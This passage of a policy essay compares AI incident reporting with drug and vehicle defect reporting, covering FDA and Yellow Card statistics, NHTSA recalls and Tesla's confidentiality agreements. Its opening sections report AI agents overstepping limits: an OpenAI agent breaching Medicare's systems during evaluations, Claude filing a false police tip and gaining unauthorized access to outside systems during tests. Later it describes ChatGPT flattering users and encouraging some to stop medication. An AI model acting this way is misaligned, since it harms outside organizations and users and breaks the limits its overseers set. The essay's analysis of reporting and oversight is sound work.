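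OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. It used an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody noticed the email until a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness on September 15, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

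OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and the government caused part of the delay. Even so, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Like many of its own users, OpenAI had written to a general inbox and waited for someone to read the message.

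A month after the Medicare breach, on July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On one of these, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the tip went to spam and never reached the police. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, and then found it in the website's records.

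Two days after that, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several incidents of this kind without naming the organizations. Anthropic said that the organizations had asked not to be named and that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names, readers could not check its judgment that the real-world impact had been minimal. The public learned of Philadelphia's involvement from a police statement, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported the same day.

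Services Australia and the Philadelphia police, the organizations affected in these two cases, were not using ChatGPT or Claude. They had no account at stake, so the threat of a ban did not keep them quiet. They said nothing because they did not know what had happened. The police had the tip in their records for almost three months, but nothing in it showed that a machine had written it. A promise not to close anyone's account would not have brought either incident to light sooner.

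In October 2026 a White House task force on AI responded to Anthropic's disclosures by announcing that companies across the industry must give notice of such incidents immediately and fix them, Curi reported. Faster notice would have helped, but a company has to discover an incident before it can report it, and its first search may not be enough.

On July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some of the transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

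Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. The search found no further cases as severe as the first four. User reports could not replace a search on that scale. But the company found the gap in its first search because it was preparing to show its records to someone else. This supports the argument by Brundage and colleagues that outsiders should not have to rely only on what companies choose to disclose.

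A search also finds only what it is designed to look for. A scan for web addresses in test transcripts would not pick up a delusion like Brooks's. Users can report failures that nobody at the company thought to look for, though they don't see every failure that a company search can find.

### The press and social media

Users who can't get a company to help often go public. This sometimes seems to work. Mark Russo and the man with the television both got their accounts back after journalists or the public took an interest. News coverage can also attract people with the skill to investigate, such as Steven Adler, who investigated Brooks's conversation.

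But the outcome depends on whether anyone pays attention, and journalists can follow up only a few of the stories they receive. Companies don't always answer journalists' questions. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on FedScoop's article, and xAI did not respond. OpenAI had not replied to Gizmodo by the time the site published the complaints about ChatGPT.

Going public also carries the clearest risk to a user's account, as Tim Boucher's ban from Midjourney suggests. Journalists can withhold a source's name and users can post under a pseudonym, but the company may still identify the user from a long excerpt of the conversation. A short excerpt is safer but gives readers less reason to believe it.

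### The routes compared

The table applies to a user who reports a failure they came across in ordinary use. "None" in the last column means the route offers no protection against a ban, not that a ban is likely.

| Route | Who can use it | Reporter's identity | Reply | Publication | Account protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's button or safety email | Any user; an email needs no account | The company can usually work it out | Unreliable | No | None |
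| Bug bounty | Testers who accept the rules, sometimes by invitation | Known to the company | Usually, since it must decide whether to pay | Often restricted | Only for permitted testing |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, normally with a link to a public account | Optional | Editors decide whether to list the case | Yes | None |
| OECD monitor | Nobody directly; it draws on news stories | As in the news story | No | Yes | None |
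| Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | Hidden in released documents | Not to each complaint | Only after a records request | None |
| California's SB 53 portal | Anyone, but only for critical safety incidents | Confidential | None promised | Anonymized yearly report, due from 2027 | None |
| Complaint under the EU's AI Act | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | Depends on the authority | Depends on the authority | Not routine | None |
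| Press or social media | Anyone, though the press covers few cases | The user's choice, unless the transcript gives it away | Sometimes, if the case attracts attention | Yes | None |

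## How drug side effects are reported

A drug company can't stop one patient from taking its medicine, so a patient who reports a side effect risks much less than a chatbot user who reports a dangerous answer. Drug reporting therefore gives some idea of how many people report problems when the manufacturer has little power over them. Regulators have also developed methods for finding real dangers among thousands of unproven reports, and several proposals for AI borrow these methods.

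*Pharmacovigilance* is the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. Clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal every danger, as Lakhan (2026) explains in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System*. If a drug seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of missing the problem. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will be harmed, but regulators will learn of it only if someone tells them.

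### From an itch to a warning label

Cetirizine, sold as Zyrtec, is an allergy medicine that many people buy without a prescription. Suppose someone takes it every day for six months, stops, and soon itches too badly to sleep. They can report this to MedWatch, the reporting program of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on a form that asks what happened and which product they suspect. They can also complain to the manufacturer or tell a doctor, who may report it but usually doesn't have to.

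Reports of drug side effects go into the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which the FDA launched in March 2026. The system is replacing seven databases that together took in about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and other products. Each drug report gets a code from a standard medical dictionary, so "itching all over" and "pruritus" count as the same event. Reviewers then look for events that turn up unusually often with one drug. Every quarter the FDA posts a list of potential new risks, but listing a drug does not mean the agency has found it to be dangerous.

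Fox News reported that the FDA counted 209 cases of itching after people stopped taking cetirizine or a closely related drug, levocetirizine, between April 2017 and July 2023. Of these cases, 197 were in the United States. The itching commonly followed at least three months of use, according to ConsultantLive's *FDA warns about rare severe itching after stopping cetirizine or levocetirizine*. The FDA concluded that stopping the drugs caused the itching, though it did not know the mechanism. On May 16, 2025, it announced that it was requiring a warning.

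None of the 209 people could have established this alone, because itching has many causes and someone who stops taking an allergy drug might reasonably expect their allergy to return. The process was also slow. The warning came eight years after the first case in the count and 22 months after the last.

The United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a similar system, the Yellow Card scheme. It has received more than 1.3 million reports since 1963, and the public now sends more of them than any other group, according to the MHRA. Wales, with about 3 million people, produced 3,757 reports in 2024–25, according to YCC Wales, or about one for every 800 residents. By contrast, Gizmodo obtained 93 complaints about ChatGPT sent to the US Federal Trade Commission over roughly a year. These counts can't be used to compare how dangerous the products are, but they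 show how many more reports a well-known system can collect.

### The manufacturer's duty to pass reports on

Many patients complain to the company that made the drug, and in the United States the company must pass those complaints on to the FDA. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) trace the history of this rule in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had sold without safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a drug could go on sale, and in 1962 it required companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA.

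A drug company that learns of a serious reaction not listed on the drug's label must generally tell the FDA within 15 calendar days. Serious reactions include those that cause death, hospitalization or lasting disability. Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* calls these 15-day reports "expedited." Companies report most other reactions in periodic batches. The duty to report applies whether the company heard from a doctor or a patient, as CU Anschutz's *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* explains.

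American law places no comparable duty on OpenAI or Anthropic when an ordinary user reports a dangerous answer. Unless a narrow law such as California's SB 53 applies, the company decides whether to tell anyone outside about the report.

The drug rule also makes it riskier for a company to withhold a complaint, because the same patient may have reported it to the FDA. CU Anschutz notes that the database contains pairs of reports on the same event, one from the consumer and one from the company. These duplicates make cases harder to count, but they could also help the agency check whether companies forward the complaints they receive.

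### Confidential reports and unproven suspicions

A patient who reports a side effect through MedWatch can ask the FDA not to give their name to the manufacturer. Federal rules also protect the identity of people who report voluntarily, with narrow exceptions. A report is still useful without a name because, by international convention, a valid report needs only a real patient, someone to report the case, a suspected product and an adverse event.

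The FDA does not require reporters to prove that a drug caused an adverse event, and the MHRA tells people to report even if they are unsure. Filing a report is not an admission of anything.

This standard is low because the reports are meant to help regulators notice new side effects. A patient can't tell whether a drug or an illness caused a symptom, and often a doctor can't either. If regulators accepted only proven cases, they would mostly hear about side effects they already knew about. They therefore accept unproven cases, even though many are coincidences.

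California's SB 53 portal requires much more of a person reporting an AI incident, who has to explain why the incident meets a legal definition. Drug regulators do that sort of analysis themselves after receiving a report.

### Finding a pattern in the reports

Regulators look for patterns with simple statistics. One of the most common is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), which divides the share of one product's reports that concern a particular event by the same share for all other products. The numbers below are invented.

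| | Reports of the event | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| One product | *a* = 20 | *b* = 180 |
| All other products | *c* = 400 | *d* = 19,600 |

The formula is

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)].

If an event makes up 10% of a product's reports (20 of 200) and 2% of the reports on other products (400 of 20,000), its proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 5. Reviewers commonly take a closer look when the PRR is at least 2, the event appears in at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

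The PRR formula doesn't include the number of people who use the product, so a PRR of 5 does not mean that users are five times as likely to suffer the event. Regulators often don't know how many people use a product, so it is useful that they can calculate the ratio without that number. A general reluctance to report doesn't change the ratio either. If half the people who would have reported anything about this product stay silent, *a* and *b* both halve and the PRR is still 5.

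Fear of a ban probably wouldn't reduce all reports equally. Suppose the product is a chatbot and the event is an answer that encourages self-harm. Someone who reports that answer may have to hand over a conversation that they think breaks the rules, while someone who complains that the chatbot got a date wrong has nothing to hide. Fear could then reduce *a* and leave *b* unchanged.

If fear halves *a*, the event makes up 10 of 190 reports and the PRR falls to about 2.6. The problem would still pass the usual threshold, but it would look half as bad and might be investigated later. If fear keeps 13 of the 20 people from reporting, the PRR drops to about 1.9 and no longer passes the threshold. A company whose users are afraid of it could therefore appear safer than its competitors.

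If users fear every company equally, the distortion nearly disappears. Halving both *a* and *c* gives a PRR of about 5.2. But with fewer reports the result is less certain, and the 95% confidence interval widens from 3.3–7.7 to 2.8–9.7. Rare failures are affected most, because one that would have produced four reports now produces two, which is below the usual minimum.

This gives companies a reason not to reassure their users. In the example where fear halves only *a*, a company's PRR would rise from 2.6 to 5 if it persuaded its users not to be afraid, even though its chatbot had not changed. Companies would have less reason to worry about this if they all made the same promise at once, or if whoever compared them took their treatment of reporters into account.

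The calculation also requires reports on several companies' products in one place. People don't send OpenAI their complaints about Claude, so OpenAI's reports let it compare only its own models with each other.

Even a good overall ratio can hide who is at risk. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Doctors noticed cases after COVID-19 vaccination began, and researchers later analyzed reports in the US vaccine database and found that the extra risk appeared to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by demographic group could have confirmed this sooner. A chatbot failure that mainly affects teenagers could go unnoticed among adults' reports in the same way.

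### How much goes unreported

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in these studies searched intensively for drug reactions, then checked how many had been reported to the official system. In the median study, 94% had not been reported, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

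Severe reactions were only somewhat more likely to reach the authorities. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85% still went unreported. A Canadian study found 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years. Only 4% had reached the national monitoring program, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

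If the median underreporting rate of 94% applied to itching after cetirizine, the 209 known cases would represent about 3,500. At 82% the total would be about 1,200, and at 98% it would be more than 10,000. No one can estimate the amount of harm from the number of reports without knowing which of these rates applies.

Hazell and Shakir's figure is 20 years old and mostly reflects reporting by doctors and hospitals, so it is weak evidence of what share of chatbot failures users report. It does show that a reporting system can miss most of the harm even when no one can lose access to the product by reporting it. If AI companies heard about only one failure in 20, that alone would not be evidence that users feared a ban.

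*Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies of why patients do not report side effects. Ten studies found ignorance, such as not recognizing a side effect or not knowing that patients could report one. Six found complacency, mostly a belief that any drug on the market must be safe or that its serious effects are already known. Six found what the reviewers call lethargy, such as feeling that reporting takes too much time. Some patients also said that the authorities had not responded to earlier reports.

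The reviewers sorted these answers using a standard list of reasons that includes fear. Patients did not cite fear, although earlier studies had found it among health professionals. This may be because a doctor's report may contain evidence of their own mistake, such as a wrong dose, while a patient's report rarely incriminates the patient.

A chatbot user who made a borderline request is more like the doctor in this respect. The difference between doctors and patients therefore gives indirect support to the idea that people become afraid when a report documents their own conduct. That support is weak, because Costa and colleagues rated only six of the 13 studies as high quality, and surveys without questions about fear are unlikely to detect it.

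### What patients add to doctors' reports

Costa and colleagues describe professionals' reports of side effects as more objective and clinical than patients' reports. Patients give more detail about their symptoms and about how a reaction affects daily life. For example, a doctor might write "pruritus" where a patient describes losing sleep for weeks because of itching.

Patients can also report on drugs they bought for themselves, which their doctors may not know about. The FDA's new public dashboard contained 32.8 million reports on drugs and similar products when it opened on March 11, 2026. Lakhan found that 48% came from consumers and other people outside the health professions. Health professionals accounted for 48.8%, but that figure includes manufacturers' submissions, so doctors' direct share is smaller.

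Chatbot users could likewise provide information that AI companies lack. OpenAI's classifiers could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Allan Brooks, but they could not have measured how strongly he believed what he read, or for how long.

### What the counts can't show

The largest weakness of drug reports is that they lack a denominator, the number of people who took the drug. In 2026 British news outlets reported Yellow Card figures for weight-loss injections. Bro Radio's *Hundreds of deaths suspected of being linked to weight loss jabs* listed 106,189 suspected reactions and 120 deaths for tirzepatide (sold as Mounjaro), and 48,089 suspected reactions and 59 deaths for semaglutide (the ingredient of Wegovy).

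Tirzepatide may have had twice as many reported deaths because twice as many people took it or because its users were more likely to report, so the counts don't show that it is twice as deadly. For every 1,000 suspected reactions, there were about 1.1 deaths with tirzepatide and 1.2 with semaglutide, which is nearly the same rate. Neither number shows that either drug killed anyone. The FDA warns that it has not verified the information in its own reports and that nobody can use them to work out how often an event occurs.

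Publicity distorts the counts too. Lakhan notes that news coverage, official warnings and lawsuits can make people more likely to report particular events. The heartburn drug Zantac has 356,186 reports in the FDA's data, among the highest totals for any product, and the mass litigation over whether it causes cancer probably prompted many of them. In the invented example above, a news story that doubled *a* to 40 would raise the PRR from 5 to about 9 even if the product hadn't changed.

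Many reports are also incomplete or repeated. Lakhan found that 38.5% did not give the patient's age. Several people may report the same reaction independently, and Yellow Card Centre Northern Ireland includes such duplicates in its initial totals.

Regulators accept these problems because they treat a signal as a reason to investigate. They then look for better evidence, such as medical records of people who took the drug and people who did not.

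### What carries over to AI

An AI reporting system could easily copy the low standard of proof. Lawmakers could also require AI companies to forward serious reports they receive to a public body, as drug companies must.

Confidentiality would protect an AI user less than it protects a patient. The maker of Zyrtec rarely knows who takes it, so withholding a patient's name from the company usually keeps the patient anonymous. An AI company can often trace an anonymous report to an account by searching its records for text from the report.

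AI models also change much faster than drugs. Cetirizine was the same substance in 2017 and 2023, so the FDA could add up six years of cases. A chatbot may go through several versions in one year. If the 20 reports in the example were spread evenly over five versions, each version would have four, and the PRR for each would still be 5, but with a confidence interval of about 2 to 13. The company might withdraw the model before enough reports had accumulated.

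Sometimes, though, the evidence arrives very quickly. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users posted examples on X, including some in which it encouraged people to stop taking medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts served as a reporting system by showing that many people had the same problem. They contrast this with Reddit accounts of long-running delusions, which spread as individual stories and led to no comparable public response at the time. Unlike failures that are funny or affect everyone, those that harm a few isolated people may not spread on social media.

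Chatbots' answers vary, so someone has to check whether a reported failure is repeatable. This is easier for AI companies than for drug companies, because they can rerun a saved conversation thousands of times and measure how often the bad answer appears. A doctor can't ethically give a patient a dangerous drug repeatedly to see whether a side effect recurs.

A patient reporting a side effect may misremember which pill they took, but a transcript shows exactly what the chatbot wrote. It can't show whether the words caused what happened next, since someone who stops taking medication after talking to ChatGPT might already have decided to stop.

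AI companies could supply the missing denominator, because they know how many conversations their products handle and can estimate how many concern medication or suicide. Fifty reports of dangerous medical advice would be a much higher rate among a million such conversations than among a hundred million. Gailmard and colleagues therefore call usage statistics essential for interpreting reports, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also asks for better data on exposure.

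### Proposals modeled on drug safety

Drug regulators already oversee some AI products. The Yellow Card scheme accepts reports about medical devices that consist of software or AI, according to NHS Scotland's *Yellow Card Scheme* (2026). A general chatbot usually isn't a medical device, even when people ask it for medical advice. The scheme would therefore probably not accept a report about the woman whose family says ChatGPT coached her to reduce her epilepsy medication.

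Gailmard and colleagues have made one of the most detailed proposals for the rest. They compared 11 reporting systems in fields such as medicine, aviation and cybersecurity, and recommended combining mandatory and voluntary reports. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, while users could report anything else they thought was important enough. They want the mandatory list to start small because vague or broad rules could leave an agency with too many trivial reports. But a short list covers only dangers that lawmakers have already imagined. Few people would have included three weeks of mathematical delusion before cases like Brooks's became known, so an agency would have to learn of such cases through voluntary reports.

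Dai and colleagues focus on that voluntary half. Under their plan, anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience, and whoever ran the scheme would decide in advance what pattern of reports should lead to action. They argue that analyzing the reports together matters as much as collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to respond. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analyzing those complaints together.

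Dai and colleagues leave open who should run such a scheme. An AI company could ignore the results or keep them secret, while an outside group might run out of money. Users' fear of being banned is another reason to prefer an outside group, although Dai and colleagues do not raise it. They worry that people won't know about a scheme or will find it burdensome, which fits the evidence from patients.

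Other proposals would give the job to the government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting a "critical first step" and notes that some existing systems allow anonymized or confidential reports. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modeled partly on the FDA's system.

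A hub of that kind would lack one of the FDA's main strengths, which is the power to require changes such as the new label for cetirizine. The institute sets standards and cannot make OpenAI change a model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) observes that incident reporting in health care works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* offers a partial solution by classifying each type of harm as rare, spreading rapidly, or established and uncontrolled. Regulators with stronger powers, such as those enforcing the EU's AI Act, could then increase supervision when a harm moved from one category to another.

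These plans contain much less about protecting users from the company. Gailmard and colleagues recommend safe harbors for people who report promptly and honestly, but mainly to shield them from lawsuits and government penalties, as US drug reporting does for doctors. Patients never needed a promise that the manufacturer would keep supplying them, so a system copied from drug safety would lack one unless its designers added it.

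## How car owners report defects

In the United States, car owners report defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, which can force a company to fix its product. A manufacturer can't take back a car because its owner complained, but some can switch off software in cars they have already sold. Their customers could lose that software, much as chatbot users could lose their accounts.

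### From a complaint to a recall

In 2025 some owners of 2021 Tesla Model Y cars told NHTSA that the outside door handles had stopped working when the car's 12-volt battery ran low. Owners can file such complaints online or by phone. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) says that people can complain without owning the car or giving a name, although contact details make a complaint much more useful. The form asks whether the agency may share those details with the manufacturer, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. NHTSA then removes personal information and posts the complaint on its website, where anyone can search for other complaints about the same model.

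Agency staff assigned to each manufacturer read complaints about its cars daily. They set aside those unrelated to safety, such as complaints about poor upholstery, and look for several that describe the same fault. To decide whether to investigate, they use a grid that combines how often a fault occurs, how badly it could hurt someone, and whether a driver would notice it in time. On the agency's sample grid, a fault that could kill without warning enters the highest risk category at the second-lowest of five frequency levels. If the driver would probably notice the fault first, it enters that category only at the second-highest level, and a fault that causes only minor injuries never enters it.

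The same idea would suit chatbots. Someone who gets a wrong date can look up the right one, but Allan Brooks took about three weeks to realize that ChatGPT had misled him. Failures that users can't see should need fewer reports to trigger an investigation, especially since few of the people affected will report them.

If the risk looks high enough, NHTSA opens a *preliminary evaluation*, which it aims to finish within eight months, and demands records from the manufacturer. It doesn't need a set number of complaints to do this. It had nine when it opened its evaluation of the Tesla door handles, and 16 by the time it wrote to the company on October 27, 2025 (NHTSA, 2025). If investigators need more tests or information, they move to an *engineering analysis*, which they aim to finish within 18 months. NHTSA opened one on November 13, 2026, into a different problem that had drawn 701 complaints.

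Most investigations that find a defect end with the manufacturer agreeing to a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order one, and the Justice Department can go to court to enforce the order. Manufacturers must also tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of when they knew or should have known of it. They then have 60 days to notify owners, and must offer a free repair or another remedy.

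NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* counts 76,304 complaints and 38 new investigations between April 2025 and March 2026, or about 2,000 complaints for each investigation. In the same 12 months, 1,008 recalls covered 39.6 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. Most recalls therefore don't follow a formal investigation. NHTSA says that manufacturers often start a recall after informal discussions with its staff.

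Americans filed about one complaint for every 4,000 of their nearly 300 million registered vehicles. That rate is far higher than the rate of complaints about ChatGPT to the Federal Trade Commission. Car owners may have more defects to report, but they also have a better reason to report them, because a complaint can lead to a free repair and carries almost no risk.

### What manufacturers have to report

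Owners who complain only to the manufacturer can still be counted in NHTSA's data. Under the TREAD Act, a federal law passed in 2000, manufacturers must send the agency *early warning* data every quarter. This includes the number of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims they have received, and details of each death or injury that someone has blamed on a possible defect. They must also send copies of certain reports from their own staff about faults in the field. In 2019 NHTSA received more than 125,000 field reports and service bulletins.

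Like drug companies, carmakers have to pass on complaints to their regulator, but much of the early warning data they send NHTSA consists only of totals. NHTSA can't trace a complaint counted in a total to a particular car unless it asks the manufacturer for more information. Manufacturers also report how many vehicles they have built, however, which gives NHTSA a denominator for complaint rates that drug regulators often lack.

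The system depends heavily on manufacturers' honesty. A 2015 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts*, found that the rules sorted faults into 24 broad categories, though an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. A manufacturer could file a faulty air bag part inside a seat under air bags, seats or the electrical system. NHTSA's staff told the auditors that some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid classifying an incident as a fire.

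One manufacturer left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its early warning data. NHTSA had asked the company about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014. The agency could inspect manufacturers' records, but officials said it had never done so for early warning data. The head of its defects office told the auditors that it relied on the "honor system".

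A law that made AI companies count their users' reports would face the same difficulty. OpenAI could label an answer that encouraged self-harm "unhelpful" or "inaccurate" unless the law defined the categories and someone checked the original reports.

### Crash reports for automated driving

NHTSA's *Standing General Order*, first issued in 2021, also requires the companies it names to report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles or vehicles with *Level 2* systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. The companies must report these crashes whether or not anyone complains. The current version of the order took effect on June 16, 2025, according to the Department of Transportation.

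A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the outcome was serious enough. Serious outcomes include a death, a trip to the hospital, an air bag going off and a pedestrian being hit, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a summary of a May 2026 notice from the agency. The 30-second rule means a company can't leave out a crash because the driver grabbed the wheel just before impact.

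The order has been temporary so far. In late 2025, a law firm wrote on Mondaq that it was due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule. In May, the agency issued a notice about extending and modifying the reporting requirements, with public comments due by June 25. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports called mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's safety work.

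Companies can still report late. On October 10, 2025, NHTSA (2025) told Tesla that it had opened an audit because the company had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

A similar order for AI companies could cover events that leave a clear technical trace, such as OpenAI's agent breaking into the Medicare portal. It would work less well for harmful conversations. A car's sensors register a crash, but a chat log doesn't record when a user stops taking their medication. The company may still need the user or a relative to report that kind of harm.

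### Tesla's repair agreements

Tesla is the closest precedent for AI companies because it still controls its cars' software after selling them. But its first dispute with NHTSA over what customers could disclose was about ordinary repairs.

When Tesla paid for or discounted a repair it did not think it was responsible for, it often had the owner sign a "goodwill agreement" to keep the incident confidential. One owner who signed, named Cordaro, had broken down in a Model S. A New York Times story in the Las Vegas Sun said bloggers tracking suspension problems in that model had publicized his case. Ford, General Motors and Toyota told the newspaper that they did not ask customers for such agreements in exchange for repairs.

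NHTSA learned of the agreement in May 2016. On June 9 it publicly called the agreement "troublesome" and said it had told Tesla that any language implying owners should not contact the agency was unacceptable. Tesla replied that it "has never and would never" ask customers to sign something that stopped them from talking to NHTSA, according to Fortune's *Tesla to Clarify How Customers May Disclose Problems* (2016). Tesla also pointed out that the agreement did not mention NHTSA. According to NHTSA, the company had also told the agency privately that it did not intend to discourage complaints (Digital Trends, 2016).

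The next day NHTSA announced that Tesla had clarified the wording and that the matter was resolved. It added that it had not identified any safety problem with the suspensions.

Tesla may have been telling the truth about its intentions, but an owner who had promised to keep an incident confidential could reasonably think the promise applied to regulators too. NHTSA got the wording changed without showing that the original had stopped anyone from reporting. The agency's website already listed 33 complaints received since the previous October, so some owners were still willing to complain.

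The dispute also affected how lawyers advised other companies. *NHTSA, Confidentiality Agreements, and the Current Regulatory Environment*, by the law firm Butzel, advised the car industry to watch for any wording in customer agreements that might imply an intent to hinder contact with NHTSA.

If an American regulator applied the same standard to chatbots, it might well object to Anthropic's clause on "reputational harms", because that wording could also discourage reports, whatever the company intended.

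### Confidentiality terms for software testers

In October 2020 Tesla began releasing a feature it calls Full Self-Driving (FSD) to a limited number of employees and customers. Despite its name, the feature needed a driver's supervision. These drivers were testing unfinished software on public roads, so they were well placed to notice dangerous mistakes.

The technology site Motherboard reported in September 2021 that Tesla's testers had accepted a nondisclosure agreement. According to Claims Journal (2021), Tesla encouraged them to share their experiences but asked them to be selective. Bloomberg's *Tesla Fired Worker Who Posted YouTube Video of FSD Accident* quotes the agreement's warning that "there are a lot of people that want Tesla to fail".

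On October 12, Ann Carlson, NHTSA's chief counsel, wrote to Tesla that any agreement that might prevent or dissuade testers from reporting safety concerns to the agency was unacceptable (NHTSA, 2021). She also objected to limits on what testers could say in public, because these too make it harder for the agency to learn about safety problems. In an attached order, NHTSA demanded copies of the agreements and asked whether Tesla imposed similar terms on users of Autopilot, its more widely available driver-assistance system. Tesla had until November 1 to answer under oath, or it could face fines of up to $22,992 a day, to a maximum of about $115 million.

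Tesla dropped the agreement that month when it released version 10.2 of the software, according to The Drive's *Tesla Fires Autopilot Employee Who Posted FSD Beta Collision to YouTube*. The letter may not have been the reason, because shortly before NHTSA sent it, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had joked about dropping the agreements, saying they would be "available in perforated rolls".

NHTSA challenged a limit on what Tesla's testers could say, but it did not ask Tesla to promise that testers who reported a problem would keep the software they were testing. An AI company could likewise remove every confidentiality clause from its contracts and still close the accounts of people who embarrassed it.

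### An employee loses his job and his software

John Bernal worked on Tesla's driver-assistance software and reviewed Full Self-Driving (FSD) in his own Model 3 on his YouTube channel, AI Addict. In February 2022 he posted a video in which the car turned too sharply and hit a plastic post beside a bike lane in San Jose. Tesla fired him six days later, and he lost access to FSD at about the same time.

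Bernal told Bloomberg that his manager would not put the reasons in writing. He said he was told that he had used FSD improperly and that his channel was a conflict of interest. The Drive quotes his account of an earlier video meeting in which a manager tried to dissuade him from posting negative content about the software. Tesla, which had closed its press office in 2020, did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Neither article includes comment from NHTSA on his case.

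The only reason Tesla gave directly for suspending FSD was Bernal's recent driving data. It appeared in a message on the car's screen, which Bernal photographed. He said he had no safety strikes against him.

Tesla may have suspended Bernal's access to stop the videos, and the timing supports that suspicion. But it could have had a genuine safety reason, because the car also ran a red light in the same video while Bernal was responsible for supervising it. Midjourney's motives for its bans are similarly unclear.

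Bernal was also not a typical customer, since he was publicly reviewing his employer's product. Federal law forbids car companies to fire or discriminate against employees for giving NHTSA information about a defect. It is less clear whether the law covers posting a video on YouTube. An ordinary customer, who would have paid $12,000 for FSD at the time, would not have this protection.

Bernal could still drive his car himself, and other Tesla owners let him test FSD in theirs. A banned ChatGPT user would find it harder to borrow someone else's account, because OpenAI can close accounts for inappropriate sharing.

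### The General Motors ignition switch

Protecting people who complain achieves little if nobody acts on their complaints. In some General Motors (GM) cars from the 2000s, such as the Chevrolet Cobalt, a light knock could turn the ignition key out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims by June 2015.

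In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of a letter she had written to GM. Her car had shut off three times while she was driving, and the service manager had reproduced the fault by hitting something on the keychain with his knee. She wrote, "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one." GM did not begin the recall until February 2014.

By then, NHTSA had received 9,266 complaints involving the recalled models. Many were about other problems, and some were too vague to help, but others described the fault as clearly as hers did. The Inspector General's audit found several reasons why the agency missed the fault.

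**Too few people read the complaints.** In 2014 one employee screened about 330 a day in roughly half his working time, which left about 45 seconds for each. He set aside around 90% of all complaints. Of 926 about the GM cars that arrived between the start of 2013 and the recall, he passed on 27. Eleven of these were about front air bags that had failed to deploy, but more senior screeners dismissed them for reasons such as "minimal hazard".

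**Reports of the same fault ended up in different categories.** GM filed similar reports from its own employees under "Engine and Engine Cooling" and "Electrical", and a related service bulletin under "Steering". NHTSA's contractors filed one driver's complaint partly under headlight switches. This can make a pattern harder to detect statistically. If staff had split the 20 reports in the invented drug example equally among four categories, each normally accounting for 2% of reports, the proportional reporting ratio would have fallen from 5 to 1.25 in each.

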